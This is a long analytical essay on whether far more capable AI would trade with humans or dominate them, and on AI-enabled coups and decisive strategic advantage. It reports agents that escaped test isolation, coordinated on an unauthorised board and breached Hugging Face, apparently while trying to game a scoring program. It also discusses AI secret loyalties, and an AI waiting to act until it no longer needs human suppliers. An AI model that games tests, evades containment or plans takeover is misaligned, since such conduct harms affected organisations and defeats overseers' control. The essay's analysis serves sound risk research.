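People who hope that a powerful AI would find humans worth trading with often hear the reply that "we don't trade with ants". The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thought this reply was mistaken about ants, because it assumes that they have nothing people want or that people could just take it. Trade can also create something new by using one party's abilities to meet the other's needs. Ants could mostly offer work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops, carrying glue into cracks or looking for smoke inside a wall. People can't steal that work, and can only use force to kill the ants and take their dirt and a few crumbs.

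Grace also estimated what the work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raised the wage to $5 because foraging ants collect more than they eat. To estimate how much they could clear, she used a colony of meat ants that takes perhaps three weeks to strip the carcass of a bandicoot, a small marsupial. The carcass weighs 1.5 kilograms, so the colony removes about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a bread roll, about 50 grams, so the ants could clean the floor for around $5 a day, compared with about $35 an hour for a human cleaner in the United States.

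The estimate is rough, since these ants would eat 40 times the weight of the crumbs they removed. A human cleaner may also be the wrong comparison, because a $300 robot vacuum that lasts three years costs less than 30 cents a day, plus a little electricity. Ants would probably keep their advantage inside pipes.

Grace concluded that trade fails because people and ants cannot communicate. People can't tell ants what they want or offer them anything in return, and an ant may lack the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. Even a very simple message would help both sides. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving a house, they would leave, and people would not need to poison them.

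The strong and the weak can sometimes exchange benefits without communicating. Grace mentions that farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400. Citrus growers in southern China put weaver ant nests in their trees and laid bamboo bridges between the branches, and the ants ate the insects that damaged the fruit. Both sides gained, but only the growers could decide the terms.

AI systems can already talk to people, so the obstacle Grace identified does not apply to them. To the objection that a far more intelligent machine might have ideas no human could follow, she answered that useful bargains need only simple ones, such as "go over there and we won't kill you". She was less confident that people would stay useful. Ants can do many things that people can't, but AI may eventually do everything that people can, and then people would be less useful to it than talking ants would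 be to us. She expected some niche uses to last for a while. Even a party with no skills can offer to get out of the way, but the stronger side has reason to accept only if removing it by force would take more effort than the bargain, and the offer helps only if there is somewhere else to go.

The comparison with ants also understates how attractive theft could be. An anthill contains almost nothing that people want, so the ants' cleaning work would easily be worth more than the dirt. Humans occupy farmland, mines and power stations, which might be useful to a machine even if human work was not.

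### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Comparative advantage, an idea the English economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817, gives economists a general reason to expect unequal parties to trade. A party has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other things to make it than its trading partner does, so it can have one even if it is worse at making everything.

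| | Loaves in a day | Tools in a day | Loaves given up to make one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong party | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Weak party | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The strong party is 20 times as good at baking and 100 times as good at making tools. But it gives up only two loaves to make a tool, while the weak party gives up ten, so both gain if they trade a tool for any number of loaves in between. Suppose they trade one for five loaves. The weak party bakes ten loaves in a day, trades five for the tool and eats the other five. If it had made the tool itself, it would have had no bread. The strong party gives up two loaves to make the extra tool and receives five, so it gains three.

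The result holds however large the gap is. If the strong party became a million times more productive at both tasks, it would still give up two loaves to make a tool and still gain three by selling it. But three loaves would hardly matter to it. In the original example, baking them takes about seven minutes of its eight-hour day. After the millionfold improvement, it takes less than a thousandth of a second. If agreeing on the deal takes longer than that, the strong party does better to bake the bread itself.

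*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that comparative advantage promises mutual gains only under certain conditions, one of which is that the strong party has to trade to get what it wants. A commenter on that essay adds that a superintelligence that wanted something people produce could probably force them to produce it. Like a slaveholder, it would still depend on the people it forced to work, but they would gain very little from that dependence.

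### When the land is worth more than the work

Suppose now that the weak party grows its wheat in a small field and needs four loaves a day to live. The strong party could get 50 loaves a day out of the same field. If it takes the field, it gains those 50 loaves and loses the three it made by trading. In general, taking pays when

R - K > T,

where R is what the weak party's resources would yield in the strong party's hands, K is the cost of taking them, and T is the gain from trade, all per day. Here R is 50 and T is 3, so taking the field pays unless it costs 47 loaves a day or more. Resistance by the weak would raise K, and so would the strong party's own distaste for robbery. As the gap in capability grows, R tends to rise and K tends to fall, while T stays small because the weak party has only so much to sell.

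The weak party can also lose the field without violence. If it is a tenant, its landlord may ask for as much rent as the strong party would pay, up to 50 loaves a day. The weak party bakes ten and must eat four, so it can offer at most six. But if it owns the field and others respect its title, it can get rich by renting the field to the strong party for 30 loaves a day, and it never has to bake again. Its fate therefore depends less on comparative advantage than on whether it owns something valuable and can keep it. Hume's powerless creatures could not keep their possessions, because they held them only by permission.

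Human wages raise the same problem. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology that can stand in for human workers in every task, may break the historical pattern of wages rising alongside automation. The article acknowledges that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, but earlier machines took over only some tasks, so people could move to the work that remained.

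One reason is that an employer who uses AI can add more machines instead of hiring a person. In the discussion of the essay *What about the horses*, a critic argued that the 100 watts needed to sustain a human worker could run another AI system that would do the job much better. A resting human body does use about 100 watts. It is still unknown whether a computer running on that much power could match a person at every task, but food takes far more land than solar power to supply the same energy. Growing enough wheat for one person takes about 800 square metres of good land. A solar farm on that land would produce several kilowatts on average, dozens of times the energy in the wheat.

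### American horses after 1915

Working horses in the United States are the best-known example of a party whose work became worth less than the cost of keeping it. These are rounded national figures for farms.

| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million | 25,000 |
| 1930 | 19 million | 900,000 |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 3.4 million |
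| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The number of horses and mules fell by almost 90 per cent in 45 years, although the animals could pull as well as before. In 1915 their feed took up around 90 million acres, about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland and more than three acres per animal. A tractor burned no fuel when idle, and land that had grown oats for horses could grow food to sell. Horses probably still had a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as ploughing small or steep plots, but those jobs had to cover the cost of keeping the animal all year. Farmers bred fewer foals and sold many of the older animals for slaughter.

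The country has more than six million horses today, kept mostly for riding, shows and racing. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses them to illustrate what might happen to human workers. People may keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them, as in sport or companionship. But no law of economics ensures enough such jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay enough to live on.

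*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues optimistically that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise and trade with it, and that the owners of AI will spend some of their gains on things other people make. This is plausible while AI is still poor at some tasks, and perhaps for longer if people keep preferring human performers and nurses. The essay presents its argument as supported by history, not as a mathematical deduction, and concedes that nothing guarantees higher wages everywhere.

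Unlike people, horses also could not own property or vote, and their owners decided whether they bred. People with shares, land or a vote could live well in an economy run by machines even if nobody wanted their labour. But they would rely on courts and governments to protect their income, and could no longer protect it by threatening to stop work.

### Rulers and their followers

Governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume found it surprising that a few people can rule so many, because force is always on the side of the governed. He concluded that rulers depend on opinion. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he could lead his own guards only if they believed that his government benefited them or that he had a right to rule. Hume thought fear was secondary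 to such beliefs, because one man can physically overpower only a few others, so people fear a tyrant only if they expect others to obey him.

The Roman guards could remove an emperor who lost their support. In 193 they murdered Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

Ordinary workers and clerks can sometimes bring down a government too. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and made a civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, head of the German government. The army would not fire on the troops. The elected ministers fled, and their parties and the trade unions called a general strike, which millions of people joined. Many officials refused to work for Kapp, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. His troops controlled the capital, but they could not run the country by themselves.

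Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow turned the need for followers into a formal theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. A leader can reward his coalition with private goods, such as money and jobs, or provide public goods, such as roads, that benefit everybody.

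Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend in a country with a selectorate of a million people. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can pay each of them $100,000. If he needs half a million, he can pay each of them only $200. If the same money could build roads worth $300 to every person in the country, a leader who needs half a million supporters should build the roads, while one who needs only 1,000 should pay his supporters instead.

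A small coalition is also easier to keep loyal. A supporter who helps overthrow the leader cannot be sure of a place in the next coalition. If the new leader picks 1,000 people at random from a million, the supporter's chance of being included is one in a thousand, compared with one in two when the leader needs half a million. Supporters in the small coalition therefore have much more to lose by changing sides.

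The theory explains why many dictators enrich a few generals and neglect public health, but the evidence for it is less clear than its reasoning. *The Logic of Political Survival* found that large coalitions were associated with better public services. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of these results depended on how the book separated coalition size from other features of democracy. The number of people a leader needs is also very hard to measure.

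Oil-producing countries offer a partial test of what happens when a government needs its people's work less, though even these governments still need human soldiers. An oil field can provide most of a state's revenue with a few thousand workers, many of them foreign. In Equatorial Guinea, where companies found large amounts of oil in the 1990s, the same president has ruled since 1979, and much of the population has stayed poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found a great deal of oil, and it remained one. The political scientist Michael Ross concluded that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such effect when they followed countries over a longer period. Losing the need for taxpayers may make bad governments more secure without making good ones bad.

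### Replacing soldiers and officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this last need. Military and political leaders have had to persuade people to take part in a coup or at least not to stop it. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group might seize power without this support, even in an established democracy. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson discusses the threat of humans using AI in this way, not of AI acting on its own aims.

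The report describes several routes to seizing power. A head of state could replace government and military staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than any human at planning, persuasion, weapons development and hacking, and use it to gain power step by step.

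Hadshar explained the reasoning further in a March 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People can sell their labour, and although a government can lock them up, it cannot take their labour and use it without them. Anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company the size of Amazon therefore needs many people's cooperation, which limits what they can get away with. AI that could do nearly all human work would remove that limit. Money would also buy labour much faster, because a rich owner could make more copies of a system instead of finding, persuading and organising more people. Hadshar acknowledged that a shortage of computing power would slow this down. She also said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed permanently at its present level.

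All of this depends on conditions that do not yet hold. AI would have to be able to do most of the work of soldiers and officials, including physical work, and institutions would have to hand that work over to it. The systems would have to obey a few people even when their orders were illegal. Those people would also need a large lead, or enough secrecy that nobody could stop them in time. If Kapp had had robot soldiers but human railwaymen and bank clerks, the strike might still have beaten him.

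Replacing followers with AI systems would not always free a ruler from depending on other people. Hadshar describes how a company's chief executive might have one generation of AI systems pass a secret loyalty on to the next. A president who staffed his army with such systems might believe he had no coalition left to please, when his survival depended on the person who controlled the software. In selectorate theory, that person would be an essential supporter, and a very powerful one.

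Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards against these conditions. They say AI companies should write rules against helping with coups, train their systems to follow those rules, and let auditors look for secret loyalties. The companies should also share their most capable systems with several parties so that nobody has exclusive use of them. Governments, they argue, should require the AI they use to obey the law rather than one official, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures would partly restore a check that human staff now provide, because a system could refuse an illegal order as a conscientious officer would. But human refusal has been unreliable too. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, and the government found other officers who would.

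Some safeguards may make other dangers worse. Sharing a system widely prevents one group from monopolising it, but increases the number of people who might misuse it. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*, lists arguments against working on the problem, including that concentrated power might reduce other risks from AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant welcomed alignment audits as a protection against coups, but warned that other protections might increase the risk of a takeover by AI itself.

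### Rivals and supply chains

If several companies and countries have AI of similar quality, none of them can easily seize power over the rest. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post from May 2026, expects capabilities like those of Claude Mythos to spread quickly, and sees no good reason to think that other leading companies will stay far behind. The AI company Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software.

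But the post also argues that the spread of such models could make some coups easier. It suggests that Mythos reduces the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that could cause the necessary disruption. Coups have often succeeded with few soldiers and good timing, as long as other forces did not interfere. A small group that could disable military computer systems for a few hours might prevent that interference. This seems plausible for the first day of a coup but less convincing for the following weeks, because breaking into computers does not supply the clerks, engineers and police that a new government needs. Kapp failed for lack of cooperation after he already held the capital.

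The post's greater concern is who controls access. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. The post describes this as a sensible precaution, but notes that a private company was deciding which organisations could protect themselves, without rules agreed by anyone else. Some people in the industry share this concern. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Amodei was uneasy about how suddenly and accidentally power had become concentrated in AI companies.

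Rivalry among the strong may also protect them much more than it protects ordinary people. Hart expected several strong men to restrain one another while their followers lived on whatever terms they could get. The same could happen with a few companies or governments that have AI workforces, since none could conquer the others and none would need the public's labour. Ordinary people would be better off if the rivals still had to win their votes or their business.

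One objection is that even an AI-run government needs supplies of electricity, spare parts and new chips. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter doubted that anyone could seize power without disrupting these supplies. The reader added that if the coup's leaders could keep their AI running on less power, their opponents could too, and the advantage would not last. The most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from one Dutch company, ASML, so the leaders of a coup in Washington would not control the whole supply chain.

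This dependence is real, but it acts slowly. Chips already in data centres can run for years, whereas Kapp's government lasted four days. A general strike would work faster if it included the people who run power stations and repair cooling systems, because a data centre that loses grid power stops when its batteries and generators run out. Dependence on chips also protects fewer people than the need for a large army does. A ruler could keep several thousand engineers content and ignore everyone else, as selectorate theory predicts for a very small coalition. Hadshar expects companies in the chip supply chain to be among those that gain power.

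## Whether AI could open a gap of this kind

A ruler with an AI workforce is dangerous because the machines do what he tells them. Many people who worry about AI are more afraid of machines that nobody can command, which they think could one day be roughly as far beyond humans in capability as humans are beyond other animals. The argument's fifth premise, applied to AI, is that people can foresee a gap large enough for the usual checks to fail. AI would need that lead in its ability to harm people, withstand them and manage without them.

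### Speed, copies, quality and coordination

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than every human at almost every mental task. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished minds that work like ours but much faster, very large groups of ordinary minds, and minds of better quality than ours. Coordination is worth treating separately, because a thousand brilliant machines that interfere with one another's work may achieve less than a small group of people who work well together.

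The boldest claims about speed come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare transistors with brain cells. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one firing, it would be ahead by

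1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000.

At that speed, a year of thinking takes about 53 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares use the figure to illustrate what physics permits. It is not an estimate of when anybody could build such a machine or what it would cost to run.

Copying is a more familiar ability, since companies already run many copies of the same AI model at once. Raising and training a person takes about 20 years, while running another copy of a trained model takes only another computer. Training a model also takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just finished training one owns the hardware to run many copies. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, estimated that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. If 300 million copies worked all 168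 hours of the week, they would work as many hours as 1.26 billion people with 40-hour jobs, roughly a third of the world's workforce. Karnofsky's estimate depends on guesses about how much computing a human-level system needs, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

An AI that can copy itself could be both individually stronger than its opponents and more numerous. The strong are usually outnumbered, and Lanchester's laws describe how large an individual advantage has to be to make up for that. Pizarro, for example, had 168 men and no way to copy them. Hart's strong man was also outnumbered, and he had to sleep and keep his guards content. An AI could have some copies keep watch while others worked.

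The copies would still need electricity and chips, and most of the chips are in large data centers whose owners know where the chips are. The copies would also share their faults, so a trick that deceives one will probably deceive the rest, which is less likely with a group of human guards.

Quality of thought is the hardest advantage to measure, since people are good at different things. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a brother who is better at music and a sister who is better at novels, where neither is plainly cleverer. But if she were better at two thousand things and he at one, it would be silly to call them equals. This is a fair answer to the claim that minds can't be meaningfully compared, though it doesn't show which of the two thousand things matter in a conflict.

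Human organisations spend much of their effort coordinating their members by persuading them, checking their work and passing on what somebody already knows. Copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge, may have the same aims, and can give each other complete records of what they have done. But each copy acts on what it has seen, so copies with the same training may still behave differently.

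### The case for a decisive lead

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments made by speakers on both sides of the AI debate, sets out the reasoning. In this argument, AI reaches human intelligence and soon passes it, and a vastly more intelligent party can model, predict and exploit a less intelligent one. People therefore cannot control such an AI, negotiate with it or contest what it does, which leaves them open to manipulation and catastrophe. Four speakers argued this way. Twelve used a different argument, in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals competes with humanity or displaces it. Most of the pessimists therefore rely on claims about the AI's goals as well as its capability.

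Yudkowsky and Soares think a strong lead in only one or two respects might be decisive. They point out that some human groups, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have come to dominate others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning, even though their brains were the same. Their other evidence is the human species. *IABIED Book Review* calls humans the "existence proof" that general intelligence is powerful, since people had more of it than other animals and transformed the world.

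The conquistadors are weaker evidence than this suggests, because they had tens of thousands of allies and smallpox had weakened their opponents. The success of the human species is better evidence, because it shows that a lead in general ability can eventually let one species control where the others live. But people took a very long time to gain that control, and a machine that needed even a few decades would give its opponents many chances to respond.

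Bostrom therefore wrote at length about timing. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete domination of the world. He argued that a project might gain one if its AI could improve its own design so fast that it pulled far ahead before any rival caught up. He was writing before today's kind of AI existed, and he pictured a breakthrough in one laboratory more than a race among several companies with similar products.

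Much of the later debate skips this question. *IABIED Book Review* treats the power of intelligence as fairly obvious and focuses on whether people can give an AI the right goals. A more cautious Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### Whether there could be a second leap

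In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding calls it a false analogy to say that AI will be to us as we are to chimpanzees, as people who expect a decisive lead often do. He argues that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and building on one another's inventions. Both were steps from nothing to something, so they can't be repeated. For example, people already have a physics that predicts the motion of the planets. A superintelligence could make it more accurate, but that would be a much smaller change than going from no physics to the physics we have.

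Vinding also denies that bigger individual brains explain the difference. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people and can beat them at some video games. The earliest humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics if someone had taught them, yet for most of human history people had no science and only very simple tools. Humans became powerful through thousands of years of accumulated culture. If that is right, greater intelligence in a single machine would not by itself lead to a similar rise in power.

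A related argument compares the human mind to a general-purpose computer. With paper, instruments and enough time, a person can follow any procedure that anyone can write down. An AI might reach an answer sooner, but it could not have an idea that people could never understand. Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, makes a similar point about the fear that machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argues that goldfish fail to understand us because, unlike people, they can't think abstractly at all.

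This argument depends on people having "enough time", which weakens it a good deal. A person who carried out one step of a calculation every second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years for a billion steps. A medieval lord could have learned how gunpowder works, but probably not in time to save his walls from it. A great leap in capability is also hard to recognise beforehand. Someone who watched early humans talking might have thought their language a modest improvement on the calls of apes, and would be unlikely to have predicted that it would help people build cities.

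Vinding is probably right that people could understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand people. This would help people notice a danger, discuss it and perhaps strike a bargain. But understanding an opponent is often not enough to win. The Mahdist soldiers at Omdurman knew what guns were, and some of them had guns, but they still lost the battle.

Vinding's evidence from chess supports arguments both for and against AI opening such a gap. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. An early beginner rates about 300, and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Estimates put a perfect machine at around 3,600, so the distance from beginner to champion is more than three times the distance from champion to perfection. Computers took four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to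 go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997. Vinding takes this as evidence that human ability covers a wide range and that there may not be much room above it.

Yet a rating difference of 700 points gives the weaker player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)),

which is less than 2 per cent. The champion is close to perfection on the scale and still loses almost every game. How much a lead matters depends on the contest, and in chess a fairly small one settles it.

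What each side starts with also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that in 1997 a one-pawn handicap was enough for the best humans to win again. Machines have since improved, and the equivalent handicap is now about 2.4 pawns. A queen is worth eight or nine pawns, so a champion with an extra queen would probably still beat any computer. Outside chess, people start with nearly all the resources, including the power stations, the factories, the armies and the legal right to switch machines off.

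### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) around this point. In a passage quoted by Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they say that "slippery concepts" such as intelligence and superintelligence have made it hard to reason clearly about AI. They divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A very capable system with no access to money, machines or other people's computers has little power.

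dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, thinks that one diagram in their essay shows what the two sides really disagree about. It traces a chain from better AI to loss of control. On the view that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, more capable models more or less inevitably become more powerful, so the only remaining task is to keep them under control. They think people can also act at the earlier step, by deciding what a system may do and what it may touch. This makes safety largely a matter of institutions, incentives and regulation.

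In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reached a similar view through a different argument. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas. Patel wrote that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The most powerful people are seldom the best at abstract reasoning. Presidents and party leaders have power because many people accept their authority and work together under it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although a Britain full of people like him built an empire. Patel therefore expects companies run by AI to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and he doubts that a single AI will outwit humanity.

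One reader answered that human rulers matter because large goals need many people with different abilities, and someone has to direct them. Thousands of nearly identical AI copies would cooperate without having to be persuaded. They could also have both a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, which few people have together. This is a good reply for mental work, but it does less to explain how the copies would gain control of things in the physical world, unless people gave them that control or they took it through other people's computers.

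A superintelligence might not have to seize power, because people may well have already handed it over. dkalish thinks that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will speed up the spread of AI through the economy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees with them that test scores can exaggerate how useful a system is and that cautious industries adopt technology slowly, but argues that they understate how large the effects will be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really make the decisions.

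If companies run by AI outcompete all the others, as Patel forecasts, people will lose much of their economic power without anyone outwitting them. His distinction between intelligence and power is sound, but it doesn't show that intelligent systems will remain without power. That depends on people limiting what the systems can access, and the companies selling them usually earn more by allowing more access.

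### What people have measured so far

Persuasion is perhaps the measured ability most directly related to power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

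AI moved opinions by about 13 points, while the elite debaters moved them by 8.3. No individual human did better than the AI's average. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This raised their score only slightly, to 9.7. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to Save the Children.

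Most of this lead seems to have come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI answered almost at once with 294. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The finding supports the view that AI's advantages are mostly of degree, but it also shows that such an advantage can be enough to beat a world champion.

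Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, and so far they have been right. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. The best AI forecasters score about 30, human professionals 35 and the best human team 40 to 50. The essay estimates that the best AI anyone could ever build might score between 56 and 85. If a market of skilled forecasters gave an event a 50 per cent chance and the event then happened, an AI in that range would on average have given it a 54 to 62 per cent chance. Some things are hard for anyone to predict, which limits how far ahead of people even a superintelligence could get.

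The two men made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment doesn't quite test it, because someone who gives to a children's charity may be glad they did.

AI already outperforms people in some narrower kinds of prediction. In the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, the researcher Felipe Csaszar says this is partly because no person can think about every project for as long as the AI can. He found that adding a human to the AI made the predictions worse.

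Some of the largest figures for AI performance come from programming. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model made a piece of AI training code run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Speed-ups multiply, so a person who could repeat that fourfold improvement twice more would make the code 64 times as fast, somewhat more than the AI achieved. Dividing 52 by 4 to get a thirteenfold gap is therefore misleading. It is unclear whether people could repeat the improvement, because later improvements are usually harder to find. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

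| Task | People | AI | AI's figure divided by people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing opinions, against elite debaters | 8.3 points | about 13 points | 1.6 |
| Changing opinions, against ordinary people | 4.7 points | about 13 points | 2.7 |
| Raising donations, against canvassers | – | – | more than 3 |
| Speeding up training code | 4-fold in 4 to 8 hours | 52-fold | 13, but misleading |
| Forecasting, against professionals | 35 | 30 | below 1 |

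The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with nobody defending it. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that an early version of Claude Mythos had become the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute found that the newest models were ahead of its earlier trend for such tasks.

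None of these figures measures power over a population. For that, an AI would have to get very many people to do things they would otherwise refuse, and continue to do so while they organised against it. The participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to talk, each heard only one side, and none had reason to see the other party as an enemy. In an election, both campaigns could use AI, which would cancel much of the advantage. The training code and the simulated network had no means of resisting the AI or switching it off.

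A dangerous system would also need several abilities together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists deception and the ability to make and maintain copies of itself among the capabilities that could let an AI undermine control, and it stresses their combination. A system that excels at one but is poor at another may fail at the first step that requires both.

### The Hugging Face incident

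In July 2026 a group of AI systems undermined control on a small scale, outside any simulation. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, which are AI systems that use a computer to carry out tasks with many steps. Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 agents joined the attack.

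METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. If so, they were not hostile to Hugging Face, and the incident was much more like the example of the anthill in the path of a dam than like a war.

The break-in took real skill, but human hackers break into companies too, so it doesn't show an ability beyond that of people. Having many agents probably helped, because they exchanged about 58 messages and files each, and what one found out could be useful to all the others. To separate the effect of numbers from that of skill, somebody would have to repeat the test with one agent, then ten, then a hundred. About 500 agents did not take part in the attack, so training had not made them all act together.

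Weak safeguards are the most certain part of the explanation. The attack would not have happened if the agents had been unable to reach one another or the outside world. This was not the only such failure. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes several cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had traced breaches of three organisations to misconfigured tests.

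But whether a safeguard is strong enough depends on what it has to contain. The same isolation might have been adequate for the models of two years earlier. OpenAI employs many people who understand this risk, and it still misjudged what its agents could do.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes between levels of control, and losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. OpenAI lost control of what its agents were doing, but it kept control of the computers they ran on and contained the agents once it found out. It later paused part of its training for two weeks. The gap in capability between these agents and the people responsible for them was therefore nowhere near decisive.

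According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack until 20 July, nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Control that takes nine days to work is enough for an intrusion whose damage people can repair, but it would come too late to prevent irreversible harm done within a week.

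### Experiments, factories and institutions

A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person still has to wait for concrete to set. *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, in the magazine Persuasion, argues that growth depends on building physical objects. A machine may design a better mousetrap, but making it takes materials and equipment that the machine does not control.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and AI makes the thinking s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

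1 / ((1 - f) + f/s).

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, even an infinitely fast thinker only doubles the project's speed, and if it takes up 90 per cent, the limit is a tenfold increase. A 10,000-fold lead in thinking speed can therefore produce less than a tenfold lead in results.

The formula assumes that the physical work stays the same. A better thinker might need fewer experiments, or replace some of them with calculations. It could also hire people over the internet to do the physical part. These possibilities weaken the objection but don't remove it, since even very good theories usually need testing and hired workers can become suspicious.

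To manage without people, a dangerous AI would have to replace mines, chip factories and power stations, or find another way to run them, which would probably take years. Breaking into computers or deceiving people takes hardly any construction, so an AI could become able to do great harm long before it could survive the loss of its human suppliers. A system that planned ahead and wanted to keep running would have a strong reason to wait until it no longer needed them, but a system that was careless or had no interest in its own future would not.

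AI could make events move too fast for human institutions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which a hundred years of change happens in ten. At that rate, the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have been over in about 31 hours. Legislatures and courts would still take as long as they do now to make decisions. Forethought recommends starting early on rules and on AI tools that support human decision-making, so that both are ready when events speed up.

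### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, a lead could grow quickly. Axios reports that investors are increasingly backing this idea. Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it, and OpenAI has hired Lilian Weng to lead its work on self-improving AI.

Such a process need not run away. Suppose that human researchers improve an AI by 10 per cent, and that the better AI then finds a further improvement k times as large, and so on. Leaving compounding aside, the total is

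10 / (1 - k) per cent.

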